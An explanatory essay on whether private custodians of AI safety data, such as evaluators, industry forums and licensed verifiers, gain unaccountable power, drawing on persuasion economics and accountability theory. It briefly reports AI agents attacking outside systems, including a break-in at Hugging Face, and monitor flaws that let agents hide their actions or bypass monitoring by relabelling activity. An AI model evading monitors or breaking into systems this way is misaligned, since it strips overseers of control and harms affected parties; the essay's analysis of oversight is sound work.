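# Whether Non-State Custodians of AI Safety Data Become Unaccountable Power Centers

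## What is a custodian of AI safety data, and why place one outside government?

Companies that build advanced AI increasingly share information about their systems with private organizations but not with the public. Between 21 July and 11 August 2026, for example, two safety nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, tested the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision). OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could cut sensitive passages, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

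Evidence of this kind can determine whether a company trains or releases a model. Supporters of private custody don't want any single government to control the evidence. Critics answer that private custody gives that power to people voters cannot remove.

### The main terms

*AI safety data* means non-public evidence about what an AI model can do, how it has misbehaved and how well its safeguards work. One example is the findings at OpenAI, which included a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. Another is a model's raw chain of thought, the unedited text it generates while working through a task. The details of how a company reached a score it published at a model's release often count too, but the score itself does not because it is public.

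A *frontier developer* is a company, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, that trains the most capable AI models. Lawmakers need a more precise definition, and the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a pending U.S. House bill, sets the threshold at models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heaviest duties would apply only to developers with revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years.

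An *evaluator* is an outside organization that tests a developer's models or safeguards, usually under contract. METR, the best-known example, reviewed redacted and unredacted drafts of Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work (METR, 2025).

That access also makes METR a *custodian*, meaning a body that holds AI safety data it did not produce, or produced only through access a developer granted, and that has some say over who sees it. A custodian can hold data without keeping a copy. The two researchers at OpenAI worked on company devices that never left the premises, so they presumably carried some of what they learned only in memory. A custodian may also have little say over who sees the data. METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's public post on the model GPT-5.6 Sol. Government offices can be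 custodians too; a *non-state custodian* is one that belongs to no government.

Lawmakers and commentators look to two further kinds of private body as models. An *independent verification organization* (IVO) is a private body that a government licenses or designates to judge whether AI developers manage risk adequately. California wrote the category into law with SB 813, signed on 9 September 2026. No IVO exists under the law yet, and the chaptered text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to work out how to designate one. A *self-regulatory organization* (SRO) is a private body run or funded by an industry that makes and enforces rules for that industry, usually under a public agency. The standard American example is FINRA, which regulates brokerage firms under the Securities and Exchange Commission; frontier AI has no body with comparable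 powers.

### Three routes for the same evidence

A developer that learns something worrying about its model can publish it, report it confidentially to a government, or deposit it with a private body.

Publication lets anyone check the developer's reasoning, including people the developer would not have chosen. It also informs attackers and competitors, so laws that require it usually allow redactions. California's SB 53 already requires large frontier developers to post a safety framework on their websites, according to the digest on CalMatters. The FRONTIER Act would also require a report on each new frontier model. It would let developers redact material to protect trade secrets, risk-prevention mechanisms, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they would have to describe and justify each redaction. Because these exceptions are so broad, readers will probably learn a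 company's procedures and conclusions more often than the evidence behind them.

A confidential report to government gives the evidence to an authority that can act, while keeping it from rivals and attackers. SB 53 requires developers to send summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would report serious safety incidents to an Under Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and large developers would normally summarize the risks of their internally used models every three months. The Under Secretary would have to restrict the reports to staff with a specific need to know. Congress and the President would receive an anonymized, aggregated account of the incidents each year. The bill is still at an early stage. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its introduction on 23 July 2026 and its referral to two House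 committees. Developers also make confidential reports voluntarily, as OpenAI does through its agreements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute.

Companies can deposit safety data privately in several ways, and what they expose depends on who receives it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, runs a March 2025 agreement under which Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI exchange information. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists three permitted subjects: exploitable weaknesses in models, threats from people trying to access or manipulate models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Recipients may use what they learn only for safety and security. Competitors therefore see the evidence, under conditions, but the public does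 not. The Forum said in slides for a May 2026 workshop that it plays no part in mandatory incident reporting. A contract with an evaluator instead gives access to a few outsiders and excludes competitors, although companies worry that those outsiders could pass secrets to a competitor.

The routes can also be combined. An IVO under the FRONTIER Act would see a developer's unredacted records and then send its assessment to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so this kind of private custody does not keep much from the government.

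### The case for a private custodian

Full publication is a poor default, even for someone who distrusts both companies and governments. Detailed instructions for evading a monitor are most useful to those who want to evade one. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but if the two groups had published all the technical details when they announced their findings, they would have been relying on fixes they had not verified. A report that draws on a company's internal code and documents would also interest its competitors for reasons unrelated to safety.

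Sending everything to a government avoids that problem but creates another, because the recipient may also have power over the sender. Under the FRONTIER Act, for example, the Commerce Department would receive the reports, and its Secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use on finding an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order lapses after 45 days and a final one after 90 unless the Secretary makes a fresh finding, and the developer can demand a hearing and go to court. These limits constrain formal orders but do much less to prevent informal pressure, since a company that knows the department holds its worst test results has a reason to be accommodating on other matters.

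The worry also has a military version, because an intelligence service would see evidence that a model is dangerously good at offensive hacking as evidence that the model is useful. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from "lawful activity of the Federal Government", so the reporting duties built on that definition would not cover a federal agency's lawful but dangerous use of a model. A nonprofit evaluator, by contrast, has no military and cannot fine or shut down the company it studies.

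The argument from candour rests on that last fact. The Frontier Model Forum argues in its brief that sharing information soon loses its value once participants fear penalties, lawsuits or competitive harm, and that firms will hold back if taking part in a forum can trigger a duty to report. This is plausible, but the Forum's members are the companies that would pay the penalties. The Forum also claims that the first year of sharing brought concrete security improvements, which is hard to assess because the brief doesn't name any.

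Better evidence comes from an exercise that METR ran in early 2026. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave the nonprofit access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, and non-public information about how they monitored those models. METR says this access was more direct than in earlier engagements. The four competitors opened up to a body that could not punish them, but in exchange they kept the right to leave the exercise without anyone announcing it.

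The last argument for placing a custodian outside government is expertise. Andrew Freedman, who heads Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for IVO laws, estimates in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that the evaluation field consists of a few dozen organizations worldwide. A government that wanted to do all the testing itself would have to recruit from the same small pool, probably at lower pay. This is the weakest of the arguments, at least as a claim about ability, because governments can do some of this work. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) credits CAISI's staff with finding two previously unknown vulnerabilities in one of the company's agent products. It is less clear how much of the testing governments could take on.

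These arguments favour different custodians. The argument about candour supports a forum or a voluntary evaluator, but gives little support to an IVO that must refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The argument about fear of competitors supports an outside evaluator and counts against a forum made up of competitors. Together, the arguments make a better case for several private bodies that each hold part of the evidence than for one that holds all of it.

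### The custodians of late 2026

Several bodies hold parts of the AI safety data, though nobody planned how to divide it. Much of the growth in these arrangements came in autumn 2026, after a series of incidents in which AI agents attacked outside systems during tests. In mid-September Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would place evaluators inside the company with employee-like access. NPR reported that on 29 September executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a White House document that included a voluntary pledge to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator.

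OpenAI followed on 16 November by reaching agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Zvi quotes the company's list of what these assessors may receive, which includes source code, training data and model checkpoints (copies of a model saved partway through training). He judges this to be well short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had pledged in September. California has set up a public registry of AI auditors under AB 1405, a companion law to SB 813, CIO Dive reported.

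| Kind of custodian | What it holds | Who created it |
|---|---|---|
| Industry forum (Frontier Model Forum) | Weaknesses, threats and dangerous capabilities that six member companies report to one another | Frontier developers, who founded it in 2023 |
| Nonprofit evaluator (METR, Redwood Research) | Test results, unredacted drafts and private reports, within limits that each developer agrees to | Private founders; access rests on agreements with developers |
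| Embedded assessor (Accenture at Anthropic; Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce at OpenAI) | Internal evidence such as code, training records and monitoring data, for an agreed purpose | Developers, by contract, after voluntary pledges |
| California IVO (none designated yet) | Audit evidence from developers that choose to hire one | The California legislature, through SB 813 |
| Federal IVO (proposed only) | Unredacted records of the very largest developers, which would have to hire one | Congress, if it passes the FRONTIER Act |

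### The relocation argument

The main objection to all of these bodies is that giving private organizations decisive information leaves power as concentrated as before and moves it out of *elected oversight*. Elected oversight means control by officials whom voters can remove, exercised directly or through agencies that answer to those officials. This objection is the *relocation argument*, and whether it is right is the central question about non-state custody. It combines a claim about power with a claim about accountability. The first is that a body that holds the evidence gains influence over whether developers train, release or restrain a model. The second is that nobody outside the body can make it explain its conduct, overrule it or penalize it.

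A body can be unaccountable without being powerful, or the reverse. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who worked on both auditor laws, says evaluators have told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." If her account is typical, evaluators may answer to no voter and still have little power, because developers hold it. A federal IVO would have power, since its findings could set off an emergency order against a model, but it would also be accountable to the Under Secretary, who could revoke its licence. The relocation argument succeeds only against a body that is both powerful and unaccountable.

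"Relocation" also suggests that elected officials had the evidence, or would have had it, and lost it to a private body. That may describe a law that sends a report to a verifier when it could have gone to an agency, but it doesn't describe the voluntary arrangements well. Without METR and Redwood, whatever was known about the flaws in OpenAI's monitoring would probably have stayed within OpenAI.

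## How can holding information give a private body power?

A custodian of AI safety data usually cannot order anyone to do anything. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) observes that independent evaluators can examine a developer's work and warn about it but cannot stop it. The paper uses "control" only for people who can prevent or interrupt a decision in time to change the outcome. METR and the Frontier Model Forum do not have control in that sense.

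A private body can influence a decision without controlling it. Kamenica (2019), a review of the economics of persuasion, lists three ways to change what people do: alter their incentives, make an action easier, or give them information. A private body with no legal powers can still give information. If officials or company boards rely on that body to form their beliefs about a model, the information it provides can shape their decisions.

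### Four premises

The relocation argument's claim about power rests on four premises. The evidence is *decisive*, meaning that a different finding would change the decision about training, releasing or restraining a model. The custodian has *discretion* over who learns what, and when. It has *exclusivity*, because the people making the decision cannot get the evidence elsewhere. Those people also *rely* on the custodian, because they cannot or will not decide without hearing from it. If all four premises hold, whoever runs the custodian can influence what happens to the model.

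Secret information gives its custodian no power unless it could change an important decision. A developer may have already decided to release a model whatever the tests show, and no official may be able to block it. Some findings also affect only a minor decision, such as whether to patch a monitor, and have no effect on the release.

If a custodian has no discretion, it only passes information on, and the power belongs to whoever wrote the reporting rule. The FRONTIER Act's IVOs come fairly close to this, since they could not keep an assessment from the Under Secretary. They would still have some discretion over what the assessment contains, because they would choose some of the tests and all of the wording.

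Whether a custodian's information is exclusive depends on who is asking for it. The developer nearly always has the original data, so a custodian has evidence the developer lacks only when it has found something new. In March 2026, for example, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*). Legislators, customers and agencies have much less to compare a custodian's account with, but if they can get the same information elsewhere, the custodian becomes one source among several.

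Having several sources of information does not reliably help. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2017) shows that, in general, adding competing senders has an ambiguous effect on how much information is revealed. In the same economists' *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (2016), more competition tends to bring out more information, but every sender can run any test it likes. Evaluators whose access depends on the same developer don't have that freedom, and two of them may well see the same selection of evidence.

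The custodian is only an adviser if officials do not rely on it. An agency could avoid this reliance by running its own tests or refusing any model whose evidence it had not seen, but this is difficult. Fortune (2026) notes that most expertise in frontier AI safety is still inside the developers, so an official who distrusts the custodian may have only the company's word. Law can also create reliance, as it did when regulators wrote credit ratings into financial rules.

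All four premises come in degrees. If officials could reproduce a custodian's evidence in six months, the custodian is its only source until then, which may be long enough to give the custodian power if the release is next week.

### The channels of influence

The most obvious way a private body can gain power from information is by choosing what to release and when. Charnock and colleagues consider what an evaluator could publish from an *embedded assessment*, an evaluation done from inside the company, such as the one Anthropic has announced with Accenture. The options are nothing, a bare statement that the review took place, a summary, or a detailed report. They favour detailed reports at least every quarter. The developer could redact sensitive material, but the evaluator would keep editorial control and say whether any redaction affects the conclusions. Even with quarterly reports, a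 finding could go unpublished for almost three months, during which the developer could release a model.

Summarizing information gives the custodian a subtler kind of discretion. In *Notes on axes of variation in third-party risk assessment*, Buck, of Redwood Research, uses the term "evidence-laundering" for a report that bases its conclusion on facts it does not state. Buck does not mean the term as a criticism, because the practice lets a company share sensitive evidence without publishing it. But a reader who is told only that things look acceptable, based on private facts, has to trust the assessor's judgement as well as its honesty.

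Custodians also influence decisions by defining what counts as dangerous. At Anthropic, METR found that monitoring covered only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Changing a single setting relabelled an agent's activity so that it bypassed the monitor. An evaluator who had asked only how accurately the monitor judged the activity it received would probably have rated it higher. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes formalizing such choices by having competing private bodies publish technical standards for safety and security and certify the developers that meet them.

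Under that proposal, a certificate would give a developer legal protection, which the private body could revoke if the developer stopped complying. The government could revoke the licence of a private body that behaved negligently. According to AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, a Connecticut pilot programme lets a state department approve up to five IVOs, whose weaker certificates would help a company in court but not fully shield it. Insurers might eventually base their prices on such certificates, and a refusal would then cost a developer money even if nothing prohibited its work. The same essay objects that developers would typically choose and pay their certifiers. If so, a certifier may have less power over its clients than over the courts and insurers that accept its certificates.

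Withholding safety information can give a group power over the companies it excludes. A party to the Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement may hear of a weakness that another company has found and fix it in its own models, while a developer outside the agreement may find out later, perhaps from an attacker. Because outsiders want this information, the members have leverage over the terms of entry, whether or not they use it.

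Finally, a custodian can warn people about a firm or embarrass it. Charnock and colleagues describe escalating a finding to a designated senior employee, then to the board, and then to a government body. Each step brings in someone with more authority over the people who ignored the finding. The paper also notes that developers worry an assessor inside the company will uncover improprieties that damage its reputation or expose it to lawsuits. The prospect of publication can therefore change a firm's behaviour before anything is published.

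A private body can embarrass firms most effectively when readers can compare them, but the prospect of comparison also makes firms less willing to share information. Buck notes that METR deliberately made the four developers in its risk report very hard to compare. This suggests METR gave up some of its ability to pressure individual companies in order to see more of their information.

### A biased custodian that never lies

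*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) analyses a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who wants to convict only the guilty. The same arithmetic applies to a custodian that wants models released and officials who want to approve only safe ones. The probabilities here are hypothetical.

Suppose that 30 of every 100 models are safe and 70 are dangerous. Without a report from the custodian, officials are 30% confident that any given model is safe. They approve a model only if they are at least 50% confident, so they approve none. If the custodian disclosed everything it knew, officials would approve the 30 safe models and refuse the rest.

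The custodian can double that rate by choosing an easier test. It passes every safe model and also a fraction *x* of the dangerous ones. Officials know the rule, including the value of *x*, and the custodian reports each result honestly. After a pass, Bayes' rule (the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence) gives the officials this confidence that the model is safe:

P(safe | pass) = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7*x*)

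The custodian wants *x* as high as possible without letting that confidence drop below 0.5. Setting the expression equal to 0.5 gives 0.3 + 0.7*x* = 0.6, so *x* is 3/7, or about 43%. The custodian then passes 30 safe models and 30 dangerous ones. Officials approve all 60, because a model that passes has an even chance of being safe, which is all they require. The remaining 40 models fail, and officials know that these are dangerous.

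No reporting rule can get more than 60% of models approved. An honest report can raise or lower the officials' confidence that a particular model is safe, but their confidence across all reports must average 0.3, because reporting doesn't make any model safer. If officials approve a model only when their confidence is at least *t*, the share of models approved cannot exceed 0.3/*t*. That is 60% when *t* is 0.5. When *t* is 0.9, it is about 33%, and the custodian can get only one in every 21 dangerous models approved.

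| Arrangement, per 100 models | Safe models approved | Dangerous models approved | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No report | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Full disclosure | 30 | 0 | 30% |
| Biased custodian, officials require 0.5 | 30 | 30 | 60% |
| Biased custodian, officials require 0.9 | 30 | 3.3 | 33% |

Nobody in this example lies, and the officials reason correctly throughout, but the custodian's choice of test gives it the whole benefit of the evidence and leaves the officials with none. Their threshold of 0.5 implies that they consider approving a dangerous model as bad as refusing a safe one. If they had refused every model, they would have been right about the 70 dangerous ones. With the custodian's help, they correctly approve 30 safe models and refuse 40 dangerous ones, so they are again right about 70.

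A custodian that wants restraint can use the same method. Suppose instead that 60 of 100 models are safe, so officials would approve all of them by default. The custodian could fail all 40 dangerous models and slightly fewer than 40 safe ones. Officials would then think a failed model slightly more likely to be dangerous than safe, and would block almost 80 models, about twice as many as under full disclosure. A custodian that favoured release would not need to influence officials in this case, because they would approve every model anyway.

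Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the sender cannot distort or hide a result after seeing it. They compare this to drug trials, where researchers must register the design before they gather any data. A custodian bound by a published test plan and a fixed reporting date would come close to meeting this assumption. If the custodian can change its mind, their figure is still an upper limit on its gain, because they prove that no other communication game gives the sender more. Wu and Ye found strong support for the one-sender model in their laboratory study, *Competition in Persuasion*. The sender chose a noisy test, and the receiver followed its suggestions. When two competing senders reported in public one after the other, they revealed more in total.

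Officials can raise the threshold as a defence without seeing any more evidence. In the table, this doesn't lead them to refuse any safe models, but only because this custodian can identify every safe model. Real tests are much less reliable, and perhaps none of them could justify 90% confidence in a frontier model. If so, officials who insisted on 90% would refuse safe models too.

### What silence means

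The custodian in that example always had to report something. A body that holds evidence can often stay silent, and what outsiders should infer from its silence depends on whether they know it had anything to report.

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom 1981) studies a seller who may conceal facts about a product but cannot misstate them. It mentions a regulated firm facing its regulator as another such case. Suppose a firm's safety evidence has a grade from 1 to 10. A firm with a 10 will show it. Buyers then know that a silent firm has at most a 9, so a firm with a 9 does better by showing its grade than by being taken for an average silent firm. The same reasoning applies down the scale, until only a firm with a 1 has no reason to disclose. Milgrom calls the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism", and the seller's best response to it is full disclosure.

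Economists call this the unravelling result. *Disclosure models* (2025), a set of lecture slides, credits Grossman with reaching it independently, also in 1981. The slides list three requirements: the holder always has information, everyone knows this, and disclosure costs nothing. Milgrom says that his buyer can in effect verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know." He suggests dropping that assumption but does not pursue the idea.

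Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asks why managers withhold information whose release would move the share price without harming the business. One answer is that investors cannot tell whether a silent manager is hiding bad news or has no news, so they may not treat silence as a sign of bad news.

A custodian that favours release can get dangerous models approved by withholding evidence. Suppose that 60 of 100 models are safe, and that the custodian has conclusive evidence about 20 of the 100. Whether it has evidence about a model does not depend on whether the model is safe, so 12 of the 20 are safe and eight are dangerous. The custodian publishes its evidence on the 12 and withholds its evidence on the eight. It has no evidence about the remaining 80, of which 48 are safe. Officials therefore hear nothing about 88 models, 48 of them safe. Their confidence that any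 one of these models is safe is 48/88, or about 0.55, only a little below the 0.6 they started with. If they approve every model for which their confidence is at least 0.5, they approve all 88, including the eight that the custodian knows to be dangerous.

Writing *q* for the chance that evidence exists, their confidence after silence is 0.6(1 − *q*) / (1 − 0.6*q*).

| Chance that evidence exists | Confidence that a model is safe after silence |
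|---|---|
| 0% | 0.60 |
| 20% | 0.55 |
| 33% | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.43 |
| 90% | 0.13 |
| 100% | 0 |

Once officials put the chance that evidence exists above one in three, they stop approving models that the custodian says nothing about. So outsiders need to know what evidence exists even when they cannot read it. If a public register listed the 20 models that had evidence, officials would see that the custodian had said nothing about eight of them and would refuse those eight. Their confidence in the 80 models with no evidence would stay at the original 0.6, so they could still approve those.

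Rosenbacke and colleagues propose such a rule for developers' decision records. Anyone who withholds a record's content must still disclose that the record exists, and must give a reason and a time limit for withholding it. Even a statement that a review took place, the least informative form of disclosure that Charnock and colleagues consider, would help. By contrast, companies had the right to leave METR's four-developer exercise without an announcement, so outsiders could not infer anything from a company's absence.

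Even with a register, some silences would be hard to interpret. *Disclosure models* points out that when disclosure is costly, silence no longer implies the worst news. A custodian may say nothing because its contract forbids disclosure or because the details would help an attacker. Officials who treated every silence as proof of danger would punish safe models and might push custodians into publishing material that should stay private. The stated reason for silence therefore matters, though a custodian can also use security as an excuse.

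People may not be suspicious enough when information is withheld from them. In the laboratory experiments in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, participants with private information disclosed it when it was favourable and withheld it when it was less favourable. Recipients were too trusting about information they had not seen unless they got repeated feedback. Officials judging frontier models would get little feedback, because major releases are few and it may take a long time to discover that an approval was wrong.

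An assessor that assumes the worst when a company is silent gives the company a reason to disclose, but it also makes the rating a worse estimate of the actual risk, and staff with inside knowledge can tell. AI Lab Watch, a project that rates AI developers, initially gave Google a poor mark for security because the company disclosed little about it. According to Buck, some people at Google DeepMind found the rating less credible as a result.

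### When the custodian has no agenda, or no leverage

Both illustrations assume a custodian that wants a particular outcome. A custodian that only wanted officials to decide correctly would disclose everything they needed, and in the persuasion example officials would then approve 30% of models. Some nonprofit evaluators are probably closer to this than to Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor, but that depends on the people who run them now. A body that could move approvals anywhere between zero and 60% has that power whatever its current staff want, and their successors or funders may want something else.

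The more serious limit is that the developer may hold the power instead. METR and Redwood had this problem when they investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Charnock and colleagues, the investigators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They also had to rely on often unreliable AI agents for much of the analysis. OpenAI agreed to extend their on-site work from the planned two days to six.

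Like Bauer-Kahan, Charnock and colleagues worry about evaluators who want to be given access again. They add that developers may be more willing to commission one-off reviews when they expect good results. In the persuasion example, the developer would in effect choose the test and the evaluator would only run it. The developer would then hold most of the discretion that the relocation argument attributes to the custodian.

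This applies to some evaluators more than others. Buck says that Redwood does not depend much on official relationships with developers, and that it would not want to lose them but could survive without them. An organization in that position can publish a finding even if the developer is then unlikely to invite it back.

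## What makes a private body accountable and legitimate?

An evaluator that can survive without developers' goodwill may be just as hard for everyone else to discipline, so independence from developers does not guarantee that it is accountable to the public. Legitimacy is separate from accountability and concerns whether a body has the right to exercise power at all. A subsidiary may be fully accountable to its parent company and still have no right to decide which AI models the public must accept.

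### The parts of accountability

The most widely used definition of accountability comes from Bovens's 2007 article on the European Union, *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*. Critics often called EU agencies unaccountable without saying what would count as accountability. Bovens defines it as a relationship between an *actor* and a *forum*. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

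The actor can be a person or an organization. Outsiders often cannot tell which of several people or bodies caused a bad outcome, which is called the problem of many hands. If an evaluator runs a test, the developer redacts the report, and an official misreads the rest, each can blame the other two.

The forum has to be a specific person or body, such as a minister, a court, an audit office or a journalist, so Bovens does not treat transparency as accountability. A custodian that posts a summary online has informed its readers, but none of them is responsible for examining the summary or entitled to an answer.

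The duty to explain may come from law, a contract or a voluntary promise, provided the actor feels bound by it. The actor has to explain its own conduct. A custodian, for example, would have to explain why it chose one test over another, or why it waited a month to warn anyone. It could explain much of this without revealing how to evade a monitor, so the need to keep evidence secret is a weaker excuse for unaccountability than it first appears.

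Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires consequences. Bovens thinks it does, because without the possibility of a penalty the actor is only volunteering information. The penalty can be informal, such as bad publicity, and it can come from someone other than the body to which the actor answers. Many ombudsmen, for example, cannot punish an agency, but they can report its failures to a parliament that can pressure the responsible minister.

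### Answering to whom?

*Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (Grant and Keohane, 2005) distinguishes two models of who is entitled to hold a powerful body to account. Under the *delegation* model, those who entrusted the body with power hold that right, while under the *participation* model, the people affected by its decisions do. Democratic elections satisfy both models, because voters grant power to a government and then live under it. At the World Bank, the two groups differ. The Bank answers mainly to the governments that fund it and control its board, but many of its policies affect poor people in other countries.

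Developers delegate to most of today's custodians by giving them access. The people affected include anyone a dangerous model might harm, and it would be hard to give them all a say. Grant and Keohane point out that if being affected were enough to earn a say, everyone who buys petrol could demand a seat at OPEC.

They identify seven mechanisms of accountability, leaving out elections because no global electorate exists.

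| Mechanism | Who holds the body to account | What it can lose | Example | Main model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Superiors in the same organization | Jobs and promotions | The UN Secretary-General disciplines an official | Delegation |
| Supervisory | Another organization with authority over it | Freedom to act, or its leader | Governments on the World Bank's board restrict the Bank | Delegation |
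| Fiscal | Funders | Money | A country withholds its UN dues | Delegation |
| Legal | Courts | Authority, or an official's liberty | The International Criminal Court tries an official | Delegation |
| Market | Investors and consumers | Capital or sales | Shoppers boycott a brand over sweatshop labour | Participation |
| Peer | Similar organizations | Cooperation | Charities stop working with one that supplies unreliable information | Participation |
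| Reputational | Peers and the wider public | Prestige | A government loses standing abroad after acting alone | Participation |

A private body can face several of these at once. FINRA, for instance, is subject to supervisory accountability because it answers to the SEC.

All seven mechanisms work after the fact, although the prospect of a penalty can deter misconduct beforehand. Grant and Keohane separate them from checks and balances, which require someone else's agreement before an action takes effect. Bovens, however, includes a forum's veto in accountability, as one of the possible consequences. Whether a check comes before or after an action matters for AI safety data because some decisions are irreversible. If a custodian wrongly reassures officials about a model and the developer then posts the model's weights online, no later penalty will get them back.

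### Consent, results and the right to rule

*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) distinguishes two senses of legitimacy. An institution is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to rule, and in the sociological sense if people widely believe that it does. Ruling includes making rules and rewarding compliance or penalizing noncompliance. An evaluator that only gives advice barely rules, so it needs little legitimacy of this kind, but a verifier whose certificate decides whether a developer gets legal protection needs much more.

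A body may have the right to rule because the people subject to it consented to it or took part in its decisions, or because it produces good results. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf called the first basis input legitimacy and the second output legitimacy. Lefkowitz (2016), in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, accepts that international institutions can have some legitimacy because of what they achieve, even if they are undemocratic and did not arise from a free and fair agreement.

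It is hard for a custodian of AI safety data to establish its legitimacy through results. The public can judge a central bank partly on published inflation figures. But checking whether a custodian assessed a model correctly may require evidence that only it and the developer hold, and a year without a disaster could reflect good judgement or luck. The public therefore often has to rely on the custodian's own account of its results.

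Buchanan and Keohane look for a standard of legitimacy that suits institutions without voters, such as the World Trade Organization. They argue that the consent of states is not enough, since many states are undemocratic and abuse their own citizens. They also think it unrealistic to demand the kind of democracy that people expect of a national government. According to Karlsson Schaffer's summary in *The politics of legitimacy in international institutions* (2010), their alternative requires an institution to have the continuing consent of democratic states, meet substantive criteria such as not violating basic human rights, and have "epistemic virtues", which are qualities that let outsiders help criticize and revise its goals. Buchanan and Keohane ask for less than full justice because people disagree about what justice requires and might otherwise never agree to support any institution.

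A private custodian usually doesn't have the consent of states. The nearest equivalent is probably authorization by a legislature that can later withdraw it. The other two conditions are easier to apply to a private custodian. Even a custodian that must keep its evidence secret can publish its rules for handling that evidence and let outsiders dispute them.

### Audiences that want different things

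Private regulators also need legitimacy in the sociological sense, because they often can't legally compel people to obey them. In *Constructing and contesting legitimacy and accountability in polycentric regulatory regimes* (2008), Black calls the groups whose acceptance a regulator needs "legitimacy communities". Some care about legal procedure or democratic representation, and others about expertise or the justice of the regulator's aims. Some accept a regulator simply because it serves their interests.

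Pleasing one group can mean giving up something the regulator values. The International Accounting Standards Board, a private body, gained much support when the EU wrote its standards into law and the United States moved towards recognizing them. In return, both wanted a new monitoring body to strengthen public-interest oversight of the foundation behind the board. The Financial Action Taskforce had to abandon its blacklists of non-compliant countries to get the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund to help enforce its standards against money laundering.

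A custodian would face similar conflicts. Strict confidentiality would reassure developers but frustrate researchers who want to check the custodian's findings, while warning officials early would probably worry developers. Black adds that acceptance can depend on the role. She cites an argument that ICANN, which oversees internet domain names, is legitimate as a technical coordinator but not as a maker of broader policy. People might likewise trust an evaluator to test models without wanting it to decide which ones a company may release.

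Regulators can also choose which audiences to satisfy, or try to change what those audiences expect. Broad approval is therefore weak evidence that a body has a right to its power, since the approval may come from the groups it chose to please.

### Accountable to members, but not to the public

A custodian can be accountable in Bovens's sense even if the public has no power over it. The members of an industry forum might be able to question its staff, replace its leaders and cut its budget. But if those members are the companies the evidence is about, making the forum more accountable to them could make it less willing to warn anyone else.

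Grant and Keohane find the same gap in firms and nongovernmental organizations (NGOs). Shareholders can discipline a firm's managers, but they have little reason to object when the firm profits at outsiders' expense. Few NGOs have clear procedures for answering to anyone except their donors and members. Grant and Keohane worry less about NGOs than about states, because NGOs depend on their reputations and have no coercive force. Their example of abuse by an NGO, however, involves inaccurate information. In 1995 Greenpeace campaigned against Shell's plan to dispose of the Brent Spar oil installation in the North Sea, alleging that the installation held 5,000 tons of oil. Greenpeace later admitted that this was a large overestimate, and an independent certification body broadly confirmed Shell's much lower figure.

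Reputation worked as a constraint there because somebody could check the claim, so it would work much less well on an evaluator whose evidence is confidential. Grant and Keohane also expect the constraint to weaken as an NGO's credibility becomes harder to damage. Reputation may therefore do little to constrain an evaluator that officials trust completely, even though that trust gives it the most influence.

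Defenders of private custody can reply that democracies routinely give power to people voters cannot remove, including federal judges, central bankers and members of scientific academies. This is a good reply to the view that every decision-maker must be elected. Judges would do their job badly if they always did what the officials who appointed them wanted. Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, makes a similar point about the Federal Reserve. Its governors serve staggered 14-year terms, the president can remove them only for cause, and its income does not depend on Congress. Without such protection, a president could push the Fed to overheat the economy before each election. Caputo wants AI companies to give their internal safety teams comparable independence, but he still thinks outside democratic oversight is necessary.

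The comparison leaves out how these institutions got their independence and what limits it. Congress set the Federal Reserve's mandate in a statute that it can amend. Courts publish their reasoning, which lawyers can criticize and higher courts can reject, and a legislature can rewrite a statute if it dislikes how a court has read it. Scientific academies match this pattern less closely. The US National Academy of Sciences is a private body whose members choose new members, but Congress chartered it in 1863, and it mostly gives advice in public reports, which other scientists can dispute and officials can ignore.

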